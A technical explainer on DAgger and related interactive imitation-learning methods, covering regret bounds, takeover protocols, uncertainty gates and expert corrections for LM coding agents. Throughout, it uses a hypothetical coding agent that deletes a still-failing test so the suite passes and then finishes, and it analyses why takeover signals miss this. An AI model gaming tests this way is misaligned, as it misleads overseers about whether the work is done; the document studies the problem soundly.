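DAgger's original guarantee requires only that some policy in the class matches the expert well on average over the states from all the rounds. If none does, the inequality still holds, but ε_N is large and the bound is useless. According to Bagnell, either the training problem becomes too hard for the learner or one of the policies imitates the expert well.

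The expert must also be able to label any state the learner reaches. A planner with access to a simulator can do this, but a person may find it harder, especially when a label has no visible effect on what happens next.

### One good policy, not necessarily the last

The guarantee covers the best policy in the sequence. Ross and colleagues show that it also covers, in expectation, a policy drawn at random from the sequence and followed for a whole rollout. It doesn't cover the last policy, which most people would keep.

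Cheng and Boots give an example of how badly the last policy can do. The task has two steps, and the policy is a single number x, which the learner outputs at both. The first state is 0, and the second is ten times the learner's first output. The expert's action always equals the state, and the cost is the squared difference between the learner's second output and the second state. The policy x = 0 is therefore perfect.

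The policy starts at x = 1. Its second state is 10, which the expert labels 10, so training on that label gives x = 10. The next label is 100. Averaging the two labels gives x = 55, and the next round gives x = 220. Retraining on all the data makes the policy worse every time, although a perfect policy was available throughout. This example leaves out the expert's label of 0 at the first step. Plain DAgger would include it, but x would still diverge, going from 1 to 5, 15 and then 35.

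Cheng and Boots prove that the sequence of policies converges when a ratio θ is below 1, and may not converge when θ is above 1. The numerator of θ measures how strongly a change in policy alters the training problem by changing the states, and the denominator is the curvature α of the loss. *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm* (2018) restates the result in terms of *dynamic* regret, which compares each policy with the best one for that round's states. The average dynamic regret goes to zero when θ is below 1.

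Cheng and Boots also find that holding β fixed, so that the expert keeps acting at a constant rate, makes the states less sensitive to the learner and can bring θ below 1. This leaves a permanent error, because the learner never trains entirely on its own states. Adding demonstrations from the expert's states also stabilises training, with a smaller loss of performance.

Bagnell calls keeping the last policy the simplest choice and says it is usually sufficient. But the theorem doesn't support this practice, so a developer who relies on it should test the policy.

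### Forward training, SEARN and SMILe

DAgger had three close predecessors. Ross and Bagnell proposed two of them in 2010, forward training and SMILe.

*Forward training* learns a separate policy for each step. To train the policy for step 10, it runs the nine policies already trained and asks the expert what to do in the states they reach. Each policy therefore trains on exactly the distribution of states it will face, and the uTε bound follows without a regret argument. But a task of 1,000 steps needs 1,000 policies, and none of them is usable until the last one is trained.

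SEARN came from *structured prediction*, in which a program produces an output with many linked parts, such as a grammatical label for each word in a sentence. *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé, Langford and Marcu, 2009) treats this as a series of decisions. SEARN begins with a policy that consults the correct answers. In each round, it runs the current policy, tries every possible action in every state, and estimates the eventual loss from each action by letting the policy finish the output. It then trains a new classifier on these estimates and mixes it into the current policy with a small weight.

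SEARN's data contain a cost for every action, including the wrong ones. DAgger needs much less from the expert, only one action per state, but its data don't include these costs.

SMILe also moves gradually from the expert to a mixture of learned policies. In round n it trains a new policy on states that the current mixture reaches, and transfers a share α(1 − α)^(n−1) of the decisions from the expert to the new policy. At the end it removes the expert's remaining share and rescales the rest.

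| Method | What it returns | Rounds the theory asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Forward training | One policy per step | T |
| SEARN | Random mixture of policies | 2T³ ln T |
| SMILe | Random mixture of policies | Order of T² log T |
| DAgger | One policy | Order of uT, up to log factors |

For T = 100, SEARN's figure is about 9.2 million rounds. Daumé and colleagues call their settings pessimistic and tune the mixing weight on separate data instead. Bad early policies also stay in the mixtures, which is a more lasting drawback. After 20 rounds with α = 0.1, SMILe's first policy, which was trained only on the expert's states, still makes 11% of the decisions, more than any other policy in the mixture.

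### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues compared these methods on two video games and a handwriting task, using simple linear models throughout.

The first game was Super Tux Kart, the racing game in which Bagnell's cloned policy kept leaving the track. The learner received each screen as a 25 by 19 grid of coloured pixels and set the steering five times a second. The kart moved at a fixed speed. A person supplied the steering labels with a joystick. The track floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point, and the score was the number of falls per lap. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images.

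Cloning did not improve when trained on more of the person's laps, because they were all similar. SMILe still fell off the track about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds, and after 15 it produced a policy that never fell. These results come from a single track and one kind of model.

In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner chose which of four buttons to press from a description of the screen and its own recent actions. Ross and colleagues scored each policy by how far Mario travelled before dying, finishing or running out of time, on random stages averaging 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Each round added 5,000 labelled states.

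The cloned policy often left Mario standing against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its recordings never showed Mario right up against one, and the learner had no example of how to get free. More recordings didn't help. With the iterative methods, the learner reached those states in its own rollouts, got labels for them, and eventually learned to jump.

DAgger did best, covering about 70% of the average stage. Mario travelled 2,980 units on average with β at zero after the first round, and 3,030 with β_i = 0.5^(i−1). Ross and colleagues suggest that occasional expert actions freed Mario when he got stuck in early rounds, so the data contained fewer near-identical examples of him stuck. But the two distances differ by less than 2%, and 0.5 was the best of nine decay rates they tried, so the result is weak evidence for a gradual schedule. With a decay rate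 of 0.9, the learner improved much more slowly and was still improving when the experiment stopped at round 20.

With a mixing weight of 1, SEARN discards all earlier policies and trains each new one only on states the previous policy visited, much as DAgger would if it replaced its data every round instead of aggregating it. This version was unstable on Mario.

The third task was to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using a dataset of about 6,600 words. The learner's guess at each letter became an input for the next, so an early mistake could cause later ones. A model that read each letter in isolation got 82% of characters right. A model that also used the previous letter got 83.6% when it was trained with the correct previous letter. Training on the learner's own guesses with DAgger raised this to 85.5%, which removed about an eighth of the remaining errors.

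Here SEARN with a weight of 1 did about as well as DAgger. Ross and colleagues attribute this to the learner having little influence on its own inputs, since a wrong guess changes the previous-letter feature used in the next decision but not the image of the next letter.

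## When corrections are worth more than further demonstrations

DAgger requires more from an expert than behaviour cloning does. People usually justify this by its lower bound, uTε compared with cloning's T²ε, but neither bound includes the amount of data needed to make ε small. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra took that data into account and found that, under common assumptions, cloning needs no more demonstrations than DAgger needs labelled rollouts.

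### Cloning without the quadratic price

Their main result assumes that the expert always takes the same action in a given state, and that the learner chooses from a finite set Π of policies that includes the expert's own. This is the easy regime of Spencer and colleagues. The total cost of a rollout lies between 0 and R, so R = T if each step can cost one unit. After log-loss training on n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy π satisfies

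J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R ln(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set. If |Π| doesn't depend on T, the excess cost grows at most in proportion to T.

The older analysis tracks the share of *steps* on which learner and expert disagree. The new one tracks ρ, the share of *rollouts* that contain any disagreement. When every policy in Π is deterministic, the argument is short. A policy that disagrees with the expert somewhere in a share ρ of the expert's rollouts has a probability of (1 − ρ)^n, or at most e^(−ρn), of fitting all n demonstrations. Adding this up over all the policies in Π shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that fits the demonstrations has

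ρ ≤ ln(|Π|/δ) / n

Although ρ is defined on the expert's rollouts, it has the same value on the learner's, because with shared randomness the two follow the same path until they first disagree. A fraction ρ of rollouts contain a disagreement, and each of these adds at most R to the cost, so the learner's expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most Rρ.

For stochastic policies, Foster and colleagues replace ρ with the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole rollouts, Σ(√p − √q)². The excess cost is at most 4R times this distance, and log-loss training reduces the distance to about 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

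With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the short argument gives ρ ≤ 0.017. If the task has T = 100 steps that cost up to one unit each, the excess cost is at most 1.7. The older argument uses 0.017 as a per-step error rate and multiplies it by T² = 10,000, which gives a bound of 168, more than the maximum possible cost of 100.

The result depends on ln|Π| staying fixed as T grows, which is reasonable when one network handles every step, as in almost all practical work. If each step has its own policy, as in forward training, ln|Π| grows in proportion to T and the quadratic dependence on T returns. A log-loss version of DAgger then has a provable advantage, because its bound contains u in place of R.

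When steps share one policy, no method can improve on the rate in general, even by asking for corrections. Foster and colleagues prove this with a task that has two states. A rollout starts in the rare state with probability about 1/n and stays in its starting state for all T steps. Two candidate policies differ only in the rare state. If that probability is exactly 1/n, there is a 37% chance that none of n rollouts starts there. The learner must then guess, whether it watched the expert or asked for corrections, because neither method lets it choose where a rollout starts. A wrong guess adds T to the loss whenever the rare state comes up, so the expected excess loss is about 0.18T/n. Each wrong action adds only 1 to the loss, so u is 1, but a learner that doesn't know the right action repeats the wrong one.

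In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, making the task longer did not widen the gap between the cloned policy and the expert when rewards were put on a common scale. The gap did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences need a more complex policy. The learner always had the same network architecture as the expert, so these experiments don't test what happens when the learner's network can't represent the expert's policy. In that case, a standard guarantee for cloning gains a term RTε′, where ε′ is the lowest disagreement rate that any available policy achieves on the expert's states. More demonstrations don't reduce this term, which is quadratic in T when R = T. Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, for reasons that current theory is too coarse to describe.

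### Paying by the label

This comparison charges the same for a demonstration of 100 steps as for a rollout with 100 corrections. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, charge for each labelled state instead. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per round. The learner runs its current policy, the algorithm picks one state at random from the rollout, the expert labels it, and the learner updates before the next rollout. The final policy is a random draw from the sequence, followed for a whole rollout. After N labels, with probability at least 1 − δ, its excess cost is at most

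uT ( ln|Π| + 2 ln(1/δ) ) / N

The proof again requires a deterministic expert whose policy is in Π. It also does not count how often the learner is run, and it uses an online-learning algorithm that keeps a weighted mixture of all candidate policies.

Spreading the labels over many rollouts helps because states in the same rollout are often alike. In the two-state task, 100 labels from one rollout all give the same information, while 100 labels from separate rollouts give 100 chances of finding the rare state.

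For a rough comparison, take T = R = 100 and u = 2, as for the coding agent whose engineer can restore a deleted test from version control. Suppose the excess cost must be at most 1, the logarithmic terms equal 10, and the other constants can be ignored. Cloning then needs 1,000 demonstrations, which contain 100,000 actions. The standard DAgger bound requires 2,000 fully labelled rollouts, and STAGGER's requires 2,000 labels. Let C be the cost of one interactive label, measured in demonstrated actions.

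| Unit of cost | Cloning | Corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rollouts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Actions, with C = 1 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Actions, with C = 10 | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Actions, with C = 50 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Corrections are cheaper when C is below R/u, which is 50 here. The table compares guarantees, and either method could do better in practice. Its first row also slightly understates DAgger, since Li and Zhang show that a variant with fully labelled rollouts can match cloning's rate. Corrections can therefore at best tie with demonstrations when payment is by the rollout, but they can be much cheaper when payment is by the label.

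An engineer giving a demonstration already knows what she has done so far, but to label one turn of the agent's work, she first has to read what the agent did. If reading takes nine minutes and choosing an action takes one, C is 10. She could then label the next few turns much faster, which this cost model does not account for, as Li and Zhang acknowledge.

STAGGER was tested on four simulated robots, with rollouts of 1,000 steps. On several of them it matched or beat behavioral cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier tasks. A later comparison on the same robots used 400 labels for two of them and 1,200 for the others. If a label takes the same effort in either method, 400 labels amount to less than half a demonstration for cloning, and 1,200 to slightly more than one. Cloning is weakest with so few separate rollouts, so these results are poor evidence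 about projects that already have hundreds of demonstrations.

### Mistakes no expert can undo

If a mistake can ruin a whole rollout, u is as large as R and STAGGER's guarantee is no better than cloning's, even at C = 1. The labels also become less useful. For example, once the agent has deleted the only copy of a test, the engineer has no good action to offer. Her label for the state just before the deletion is still useful, but an ordinary demonstration might well have included a similar state.

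A learner that makes fatal mistakes early also has trouble reaching the states where it needs help. Li and Zhang illustrate this with a car on the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action sends it over. Now and then the car moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area. It stays there unless the learner has learned how to leave. The expert never visits the rest area, so demonstrations don't show how to get out. STAGGER, starting without demonstrations, keeps driving off the cliff and is slow to learn how to drive along the edge.

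Li and Zhang's solution, Warm-STAGGER, first discards every candidate policy that contradicts a set of demonstrations, then asks for corrections. In the cliff example, the demonstrations teach the learner to stay on the edge, and a handful of corrections teach it to leave the rest area. They prove that using either source alone can require far more data. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, cloning still did badly after its demonstrations had covered 80% of the slope, while starting with 800 demonstrated actions made the corrections much more effective. They designed this task to favour combining the two, but DAgger's usual first round of demonstrations has the same benefit in practice.

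### Experts who know more than the learner

An expert may act on information the learner can't see, as the planner in the Mario experiment did. Two states that look identical to the learner can then have different labels.

Suppose 20% of the failing tests in a repository are obsolete, and the engineer knows which ones from meetings the agent didn't attend. She labels those states "delete the test" and the rest "repair the function". All the failures look alike to the agent, so it minimizes its log loss by deleting with probability 0.2, and no amount of data can bring the loss below 0.50. The agent then disagrees with the engineer 32% of the time. Half of these disagreements are deletions of tests that are still needed, an unwanted action the agent learned even though all her labels were correct.

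A sensible agent would ask whether the test is still needed. The engineer already knows, so she never asks in her demonstrations or her corrections. ε_N therefore stays large, however many rounds DAgger runs. The developer has to give the agent the missing information or have the engineer choose her labels using only what the agent can see.

Corrections can still be useful if the consequences of a bad choice are visible. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task with N possible first actions, half of them good. The expert always picks a good one, and a learner restricted to the given policies needs a number of demonstrations proportional to N to imitate that choice well. But a bad first action leads to a state that demonstrations never reach, where one particular second action rescues the rollout. A learner that starts with random first actions has a 97% chance of reaching that state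 within five rollouts, and a single label there is enough. Similarly, an agent that can't tell which tests are obsolete might still learn to restore a test when deleting it breaks the build.

### Labelling without control

People can find it hard to give good labels when they aren't controlling the machine. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to train a robot to separate one object from a cluster on a table. Each person trained it both by driving it remotely and by labelling rollouts of its own policy afterwards, as in DAgger. With 60 rollouts of data, the policies trained on remote driving succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained on labels.

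The participants often gave inconsistent labels, and they had to guess how the objects would have moved. Under its early policies, the robot also spent a lot of time in parts of the workspace that a trained robot would not visit, where recovery took more complicated movements than the task itself.

The same researchers ran simulations on 100 random grid worlds, using an exactly computed expert policy. DAgger beat cloning when the learner was a linear model too simple to represent the expert, and the two methods tied when it was a deep decision tree, which fits the later theory. Randomising labels with probability 0.3 slowed both methods about equally, so random error alone doesn't explain the human result. More likely, people make worse choices when labelling than when driving. The human result came from a pilot study of one task, but the difference was statistically significant and is a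 good reason to let people take control when they give corrections.

### Adding noise to demonstrations

Another option is to add random noise to the expert's actions during a demonstration, as *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) does. The robot drifts slightly off course, the expert steers it back, and the dataset pairs each state with the action the expert intended. The learner can therefore train on recoveries without having to act during data collection.

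The noise should resemble the learner's own errors. DART collects some demonstrations, trains a policy on them, and measures how the policy's actions differ from the expert's. It then gives the noise the same covariance as these differences, meaning the same relative size and direction of errors, and scales it to a guess of the final policy's total error. It uses the new noise to collect more demonstrations. When there is a finite list of actions, the equivalent is to replace the expert's action with a random one as often as the learner disagrees with the expert.

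The justification uses the reverse KL divergence. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, the learner's total loss on its own rollouts differs from its total loss on the noisy demonstrations by at most

T √( ½ KL(learner ‖ noisy expert) )

where the KL divergence is between distributions over whole rollouts. A deterministic expert without noise never makes the learner's mistakes, so the divergence is infinite. Gaussian noise gives every action some probability and makes it finite, though the bound is informative only when the divergence is below 2, since the difference can't exceed T anyway.

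On four simulated robots, DART performed about as well as DAgger. On the most complex, a humanoid, DART took a third of DAgger's computing time, because DAgger retrained after every demonstration. During data collection, DART's noise reduced the expert's reward by 5%, while the policies DAgger ran earned over 80% less than the expert. This matters for a physical robot, which can damage itself while a bad policy is in control.

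Laskey and colleagues then had four people teach a robot to clear a path to a mustard bottle in a crowded cupboard. With 40 demonstrations per method, DART succeeded 79% of the time and cloning 49%. Doubling the noise scale lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because it made the robot harder to control. They didn't test DAgger on this task, so the result doesn't show that noise can replace corrections from people. They note that noise offers no benefit when the learner can represent the expert perfectly and has enough data.

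*DART*'s approach suits continuous actions, and *Bayesian Disturbance Injection* (2021) extends it to more flexible policies. The approach is harder to apply to a coding agent, because a random command rarely looks like a tempting shortcut such as deleting a test, whereas a small random change to a steering angle does look like a steering mistake. The agent itself is the best source of realistic mistakes, and letting it act some of the time brings back DAgger's mixture of learner and expert.

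*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) combines noise with corrections. It starts from recordings made with HG-DAgger, a variant in which an expert takes over when the robot gets into trouble. Software then shifts the recorded states slightly and computes a smooth path back to the expert's route, so the expert never has to control a noisy robot. Pomerleau did something similar with shifted camera images, and both methods work only where software can calculate the recovery.

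The method uses the learner's own errors to estimate how much noise to add. The learner is a diffusion model, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Adding some noise to the expert's action and letting the model remove it blends the expert's choice with the learner's. Wang and Kantor test such blends in simulation at 13 strengths and extrapolate to the error the learner would make on its own.

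They tested this on a simulated three-jointed arm reaching through obstacles. Cloning from 500 demonstrations succeeded 68.0% of the time.

| Method | Success after 1 round | Success after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 79.9% | 87.3% |
| HG-DAgger with the best fixed noise after 5 rounds | 82.7% | 89.2% |
| Policy-Calibrated DAgger | 82.0% | 89.3% |

Averaged over the five rounds, calibrated noise added 2.8 percentage points to HG-DAgger, far less than the corrections had added to cloning. It did no better than a well-chosen fixed noise level, but the developer doesn't have to search for that level. The best fixed level fell as the policy improved, and too much noise hurt performance in later rounds.

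In a more realistic 3D simulation, corrections alone did not improve on cloning's 58.0% success rate, because most failures were collisions within the first second, before there was much to correct. Adding calibrated noise gave 68.8% after one round and 63.4% after two, but the size of this gain is uncertain because there were three runs and the standard errors were over four points. A planning program was the expert in both simulations, so neither result shows how well the method works with human corrections.

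## How corrections are collected

DAgger requires the expert to label every state the learner visits. A planning program can do this, but Welte and Rayyes (2025), in *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, consider it too much work for a person, at least in robotics. Most methods with human experts therefore use takeovers, in which the expert temporarily takes control from the learner while the software records her actions. Takeovers are less work than labeling every state, but they correct fewer of the learner's mistakes.

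### One failing rollout under three protocols

HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), which Michael Kelly and colleagues published in 2019, lets the expert decide when to take over. She watches the learner act, takes control when she sees trouble coming, and hands it back once the trouble is over. The method adds only the states and actions recorded while she is in control to the dataset.

This avoids the problem that Laskey and colleagues found, where people gave poor labels for a robot they weren't controlling. It also lets the expert step in before the robot breaks something, but she has to watch all the time, which in practice limits her to one robot.

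Other methods, such as SafeDAgger, EnsembleDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, compute a warning signal as the learner acts and automatically call in the expert when the signal crosses a threshold.

Suppose the coding agent reads a function, makes a clumsy edit, deletes the test that still fails, and finishes. Under the original protocol, the engineer labels all four states afterwards. With a human-gated takeover, she watches the rollout, sees the test disappear, and takes control before the agent can finish. With a machine-gated takeover, the software stops the agent just before the deletion. The last three columns show the actions that enter the training set.

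| Turn | State | Agent's choice | Every state labelled | Engineer takes over at turn 4 | Software calls her at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A test fails | Read the function | Read the function | Nothing | Nothing |
| 2 | Function read | Make a clumsy edit | Repair the function | Nothing | Nothing |
| 3 | Test still fails | Delete the test | Undo the edit | Nothing | Undo the edit |
| 4 | Suite passes, one test missing | Finish | Restore the test | Restore the test | State never reached |
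| Later | | | | Undo the edit, repair the function, finish | Repair the function, finish |

Only the original protocol provides a correction for the clumsy edit. Human takeover also adds no label for the state in which the agent chose to delete the test, though it does teach the agent to restore a missing one. The engineer's later actions are close to an ordinary demonstration, because she has brought the repository back to a state she might have reached herself.

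The software's early warning produces a label for the right state only if it comes before the deletion.

### What a takeover leaves out

None of the three protocols stores "delete the test" as a rejected action. The agent's log contains the deletion, but a takeover doesn't show which action the engineer objected to. She may have taken control because of the deletion or the edit one turn earlier.

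At turn 4 there is a different gap. She is already in control, so the agent never gets to finish, and unless the software records what the agent was about to do, there is nothing to set against "restore the test". (PHIL, a later method, gets around this by previewing the learner's behaviour before a takeover.)

Discarding the learner's own actions also has drawbacks. Welte and Rayyes observe that HG-DAgger teaches a robot to recover from errors but not to avoid them, and that training only on the segments the expert controls can change the policy a lot from one round to the next. Intervention Weighted Regression, which Ajay Mandlekar and colleagues proposed in 2020, therefore keeps both the learner's and the expert's actions. It stores them in separate datasets and draws equally from both during training.

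This treats the absence of a takeover as approval, which is least reliable just before a takeover. In the example, the policy would be trained to imitate both "make a clumsy edit" and "delete the test". These actions have little weight in a rollout with 96 agent turns and 4 expert turns, where each expert turn counts 24 times as much as an agent turn and the deletion makes up about 0.5% of the training signal. Training a policy on its own actions also tends to change it little, because each action appears in the data about as often as the policy already chooses it. The stored deletion therefore mostly preserves the policy's tendency to delete the test, and no other label for that state gives a different action.

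One extension of this method lets the expert discard actions that would make the data worse. Other methods do not use the expert's actions during a takeover and only penalise the learner for needing one.

A more direct remedy is to go back and label the steps before the takeover. *Force-Aware Residual DAgger via Trajectory Editing for Precision Insertion with Impedance Control* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot arm that pushes plugs into sockets. The robot predicts the forces it should measure and stops when the actual measurements differ too much from the prediction. A person then guides the arm into the socket, starting about 8 centimetres above the socket.

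The software finds the point on the robot's failed path nearest to the start of this correction. It labels steps well before that point as needing no change. It gives the last few steps before the point a smooth curve towards the correction, and gives each later step, where the robot was going wrong, the nearest position on the person's path. A small second network learns to add these adjustments to the original policy's actions.

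In one simulated task, Huang and colleagues tested what each group of labels contributed, with 50 trials per version.

| Labels used, besides those for unchanged steps | Success |
|---|---|
| None (original policy) | 28% |
| The person's correction only | 34% |
| The failing steps only | 66% |
| Correction and failing steps | 92% |
| All, including the smooth curve | 96% |

Labelling the steps that a takeover normally leaves unlabelled helped more than the correction itself. This result comes from only one task, but the gap is far too large to be noise.

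Across two simulated and three real tasks, the full method succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 31.6% for HG-DAgger. The full method also has the extra network, so this comparison is less informative. HG-DAgger did worse than the original policy on two of the three real tasks, dropping from 68% to 36% on one of them. Huang and colleagues suspect that the abrupt switch to human control puts the corrections in states that don't match those the robot reaches by itself.

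The missing labels here can be computed from geometry, as they were for Pomerleau's shifted camera images, but for a coding agent someone has to go back and provide them.

### When software decides to ask

SafeDAgger's rule for leaving the learner in control is that its action must be close to the expert's:

‖π(s) − π*(s)‖ < τ

where τ is a fixed tolerance. Checking this directly would require asking the expert at every step, which is the work the method is meant to save. SafeDAgger therefore trains a second model to predict whether the learner's action is within the tolerance. Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues (2025), in *TubeDAgger*, describe a successor, LazyDAgger, that uses two thresholds. The expert takes over when the predicted doubt rises above the higher one and hands back control only when it falls below the lower one, so control doesn't flicker between them.

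EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the policy and treats disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger looks for novel or risky states and works within a limit on the expert's time.

Lemmel and colleagues replace the doubt model with regions computed before training, one for each time step, that should contain the expert's states with a chosen probability. The learner keeps control while it stays well inside the region, even if it acts differently from the expert. They report fewer changes of control than with LazyDAgger, but two of their tables give counts of 186.5 and 10 for the same four-legged robot, so the size of the reduction is unclear.

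All these signals can miss a confident mistake. For example, copies of the agent trained only on the engineer's demonstrations would all finish when the test suite passes, even if a test is missing, and the state would look familiar. No takeover would follow and no label would enter the dataset, so the agent would repeat the mistake in the next round.

A gate can also trigger requests for corrections too often or at the wrong time. *MoE-DAgger* (Heo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem using a robot that pushes a cube along a shelf. The task has five phases, from approaching the shelf to returning home, and the policy is a weighted blend of the outputs of five components, one per phase. When the weights are spread over several components, the policy might be uncertain, or it might just be moving from one phase to the next. An even split between approaching and entering the shelf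 is probably fine, but an even split between approaching and returning home is not, even though both have the same entropy (a measure of how evenly the weights are spread).

The gate ignores a split in the weights between the current phase and the next one if it resolves within 1.5 seconds. It calls a person if the split lasts longer, if the weights stay spread out in any other way, or if the policy keeps favouring an earlier phase. The robot then stops, the person completes the task, and everything the person did goes into the dataset.

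Heo and colleagues started with 30 demonstrations for each of two shelves and added about two minutes of human control per shelf. The retrained policies succeeded in 84% and 78% of 50 rollouts. Policies retrained using a gate with the same entropy signal, but without the order of the phases, succeeded in 62% and 52% with the same amount of human time.

They also tested several gates on 100 recorded rollouts in which nobody had intervened, with each gate choosing 30 to interrupt. MoE-DAgger's first request came at a useful moment in a failing rollout 83.3% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a gate based on disagreement between copies of the policy. Random choice would have found a failing rollout about as often as the disagreement gate's 63.3%, since 65 of the 100 rollouts failed, but not necessarily at a useful moment.

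The results support asking for corrections at better times, but each method collected only one set of corrections per shelf, so luck could account for some of the difference. The gate also works only on tasks whose phases come in a known order. Debugging has no such order, because a competent engineer may go back to reading code after an edit fails.

### Switching to a stronger model partway through

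When the expert is a stronger language model, a correction takes computing time instead of a person's attention. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) use such a model to complete rollouts that a weaker one has begun.

They first checked whether covariate shift affects coding agents. They ran learners and an expert 50 times on each of ten tasks, converted the history at each turn into a vector, and measured how far apart the two sets of vectors were. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and kept growing after that, even though the learners had trained on the expert's demonstrations. Different samples of the expert's rollouts stayed close together throughout, so longer histories alone don't explain the growth.

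To collect an on-policy expert correction, the software picks a random turn between 0 and 30. The learner acts until that turn, and then the expert finishes the task. The expert sees the whole history, rewritten in the expert's own format, with no hint that another model produced the first part. In one example, the learner spent 29 turns reading files without finding the bug, which was in how a program handled a list of files to ignore. The expert then found the bug, fixed it and tested the fix.

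Three rules determine what enters the training set:

- Only rollouts whose final code passes all the unit tests are kept.
- The learner's turns serve as context, but the loss ignores them, so training imitates only the expert's turns.
- A filter removes rollouts with the same action three times in a row, or with 20 or more consecutive file reads.

The random switch covers many states, but the expert rarely takes over at the turn where a particular mistake happens. If the learner always deletes the test at turn 15, the expert takes over at that turn in about one rollout in thirty. In about half of the rollouts, the expert takes over later, when the test is already missing. The test requirement also discards rollouts in which the learner did damage that the expert couldn't repair, so the least recoverable mistakes never reach the training set.

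Lauffer and colleagues evaluated the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source projects with tests to check each fix. In a February 2026 audit, OpenAI found that many of the tests it examined reject correct solutions and that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. Scores are therefore useful mainly for comparing methods applied to models with similar training.

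The larger of the two learners was a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder. It had already trained on 2,000 rollouts by the expert, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Further training of the 32B learner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 expert rollouts | 36.0% |
| 961 switched and 961 expert rollouts | 39.0% |
| 961 switched and 2,000 expert rollouts | 40.0% |
| With switched rollouts, but no filter for repetition | 36.4% |
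| With switched rollouts, but the learner's turns also imitated | 31.8% |

With about 3,000 rollouts in total, replacing a third of the demonstrations with switched rollouts raised the number of tasks solved by 20 out of 500. Later switches seemed to help slightly more. Scores were 31.0% with switches at turns 0–6, 32.4% at turns 7–15 and 32.6% at turns 16–30, but the largest gap is only eight tasks.

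The last row of the table is the most relevant to unwanted actions. Imitating the learner's turns removed nearly all the improvement, even though every rollout had ended with passing tests. Training the 32B learner entirely on its own successful rollouts made it worse than it was before training. Evidently, not every step in a successful rollout is worth imitating. For a 7B learner, imitating its own turns made no difference, but leaving out the repetition filter lowered its score on a related benchmark from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it started with.

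Ignoring the learner's turns prevents this harm, but it also means that training never discourages the actions in them. The 29 turns of fruitless file reading therefore neither encourage nor discourage that behavior.

### Labelling every turn

Lauffer and colleagues give two reasons for not labelling every turn as DAgger does. First, unit tests can check a finished rollout but not a single suggested action. Second, training on a complete transcript takes less compute, because each turn's context is the text before it and a language model can process all the turns in one pass. A label that differs from the agent's action isn't in the transcript, so it has to be processed as a separate branch.

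Li and colleagues label every turn with the expert's action, whether the expert or the learner acts. Which of them acts is chosen at random at each turn, as in the original DAgger algorithm. They pack examples that share a history into one sequence and mask the loss so that the result is the same as training on each example separately. If the agent deletes a test, the dataset pairs the state before the deletion with what the expert would have done. An expert who took over only after the deletion would not provide that label.

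The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the expert was Qwen3-Coder with 30 billion. Training lasted five rounds of 512 tasks each. The expert took 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in each of the last three.

So the learner never worked alone during training. With a 40% chance of acting at each turn, it had only a 6.4% chance of taking three given turns in a row. A clumsy edit, a deletion and a premature finish would therefore rarely follow one another, because the expert would usually take at least one of those turns. DAgger's guarantee requires the expert's share to shrink towards zero on average, but this schedule keeps it well above zero.

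Li and colleagues chose it because weak learners tend to fail early when left alone, which produces many labels for hopeless situations. They also trained on each new batch for three passes instead of retraining on all the data so far, and dropped rollouts that didn't end in a valid submission.

This method was compared with several other ways of training the same models. In on-policy distillation, the learner acted alone and the expert scored its actions. The reinforcement-learning baseline learned only from test results, on a smaller set of 293 tasks. In a variant closer to that of Lauffer and colleagues, the learner began and the expert finished, but every turn was still labelled. All scores are for SWE-bench Verified, excluding 34 tasks that failed to build.

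| Training method | 4B learner | 8B learner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Behaviour cloning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner begins, expert finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| Learner and expert mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

Turn-by-turn mixing beat the best baseline, on-policy distillation, by 3.9 points (about 18 of 466 tasks) with the smaller learner and 3.6 points (about 17 tasks) with the larger. Either gain could plausibly be luck, but mixing came out ahead at both sizes, which makes that less likely. On 100 held-out tasks from the training collection, it gained one task with the smaller learner and three with the larger.

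Distillation is the fairest comparison for mixing, because it used the same number of rounds and the same training settings. The cloning baseline had only 684 rollouts, since it kept only those that passed the tests. When Li and colleagues matched the amount of training data for the 4B model, mixing still scored higher than cloning, 26% against 19% on a subset of 100 benchmark tasks. Mixing's lead over distillation was largest early in training. After 3,000 training samples, mixing had reached 20% on that subset and distillation 13%, as one would expect if weak learners waste many of their first rollouts.

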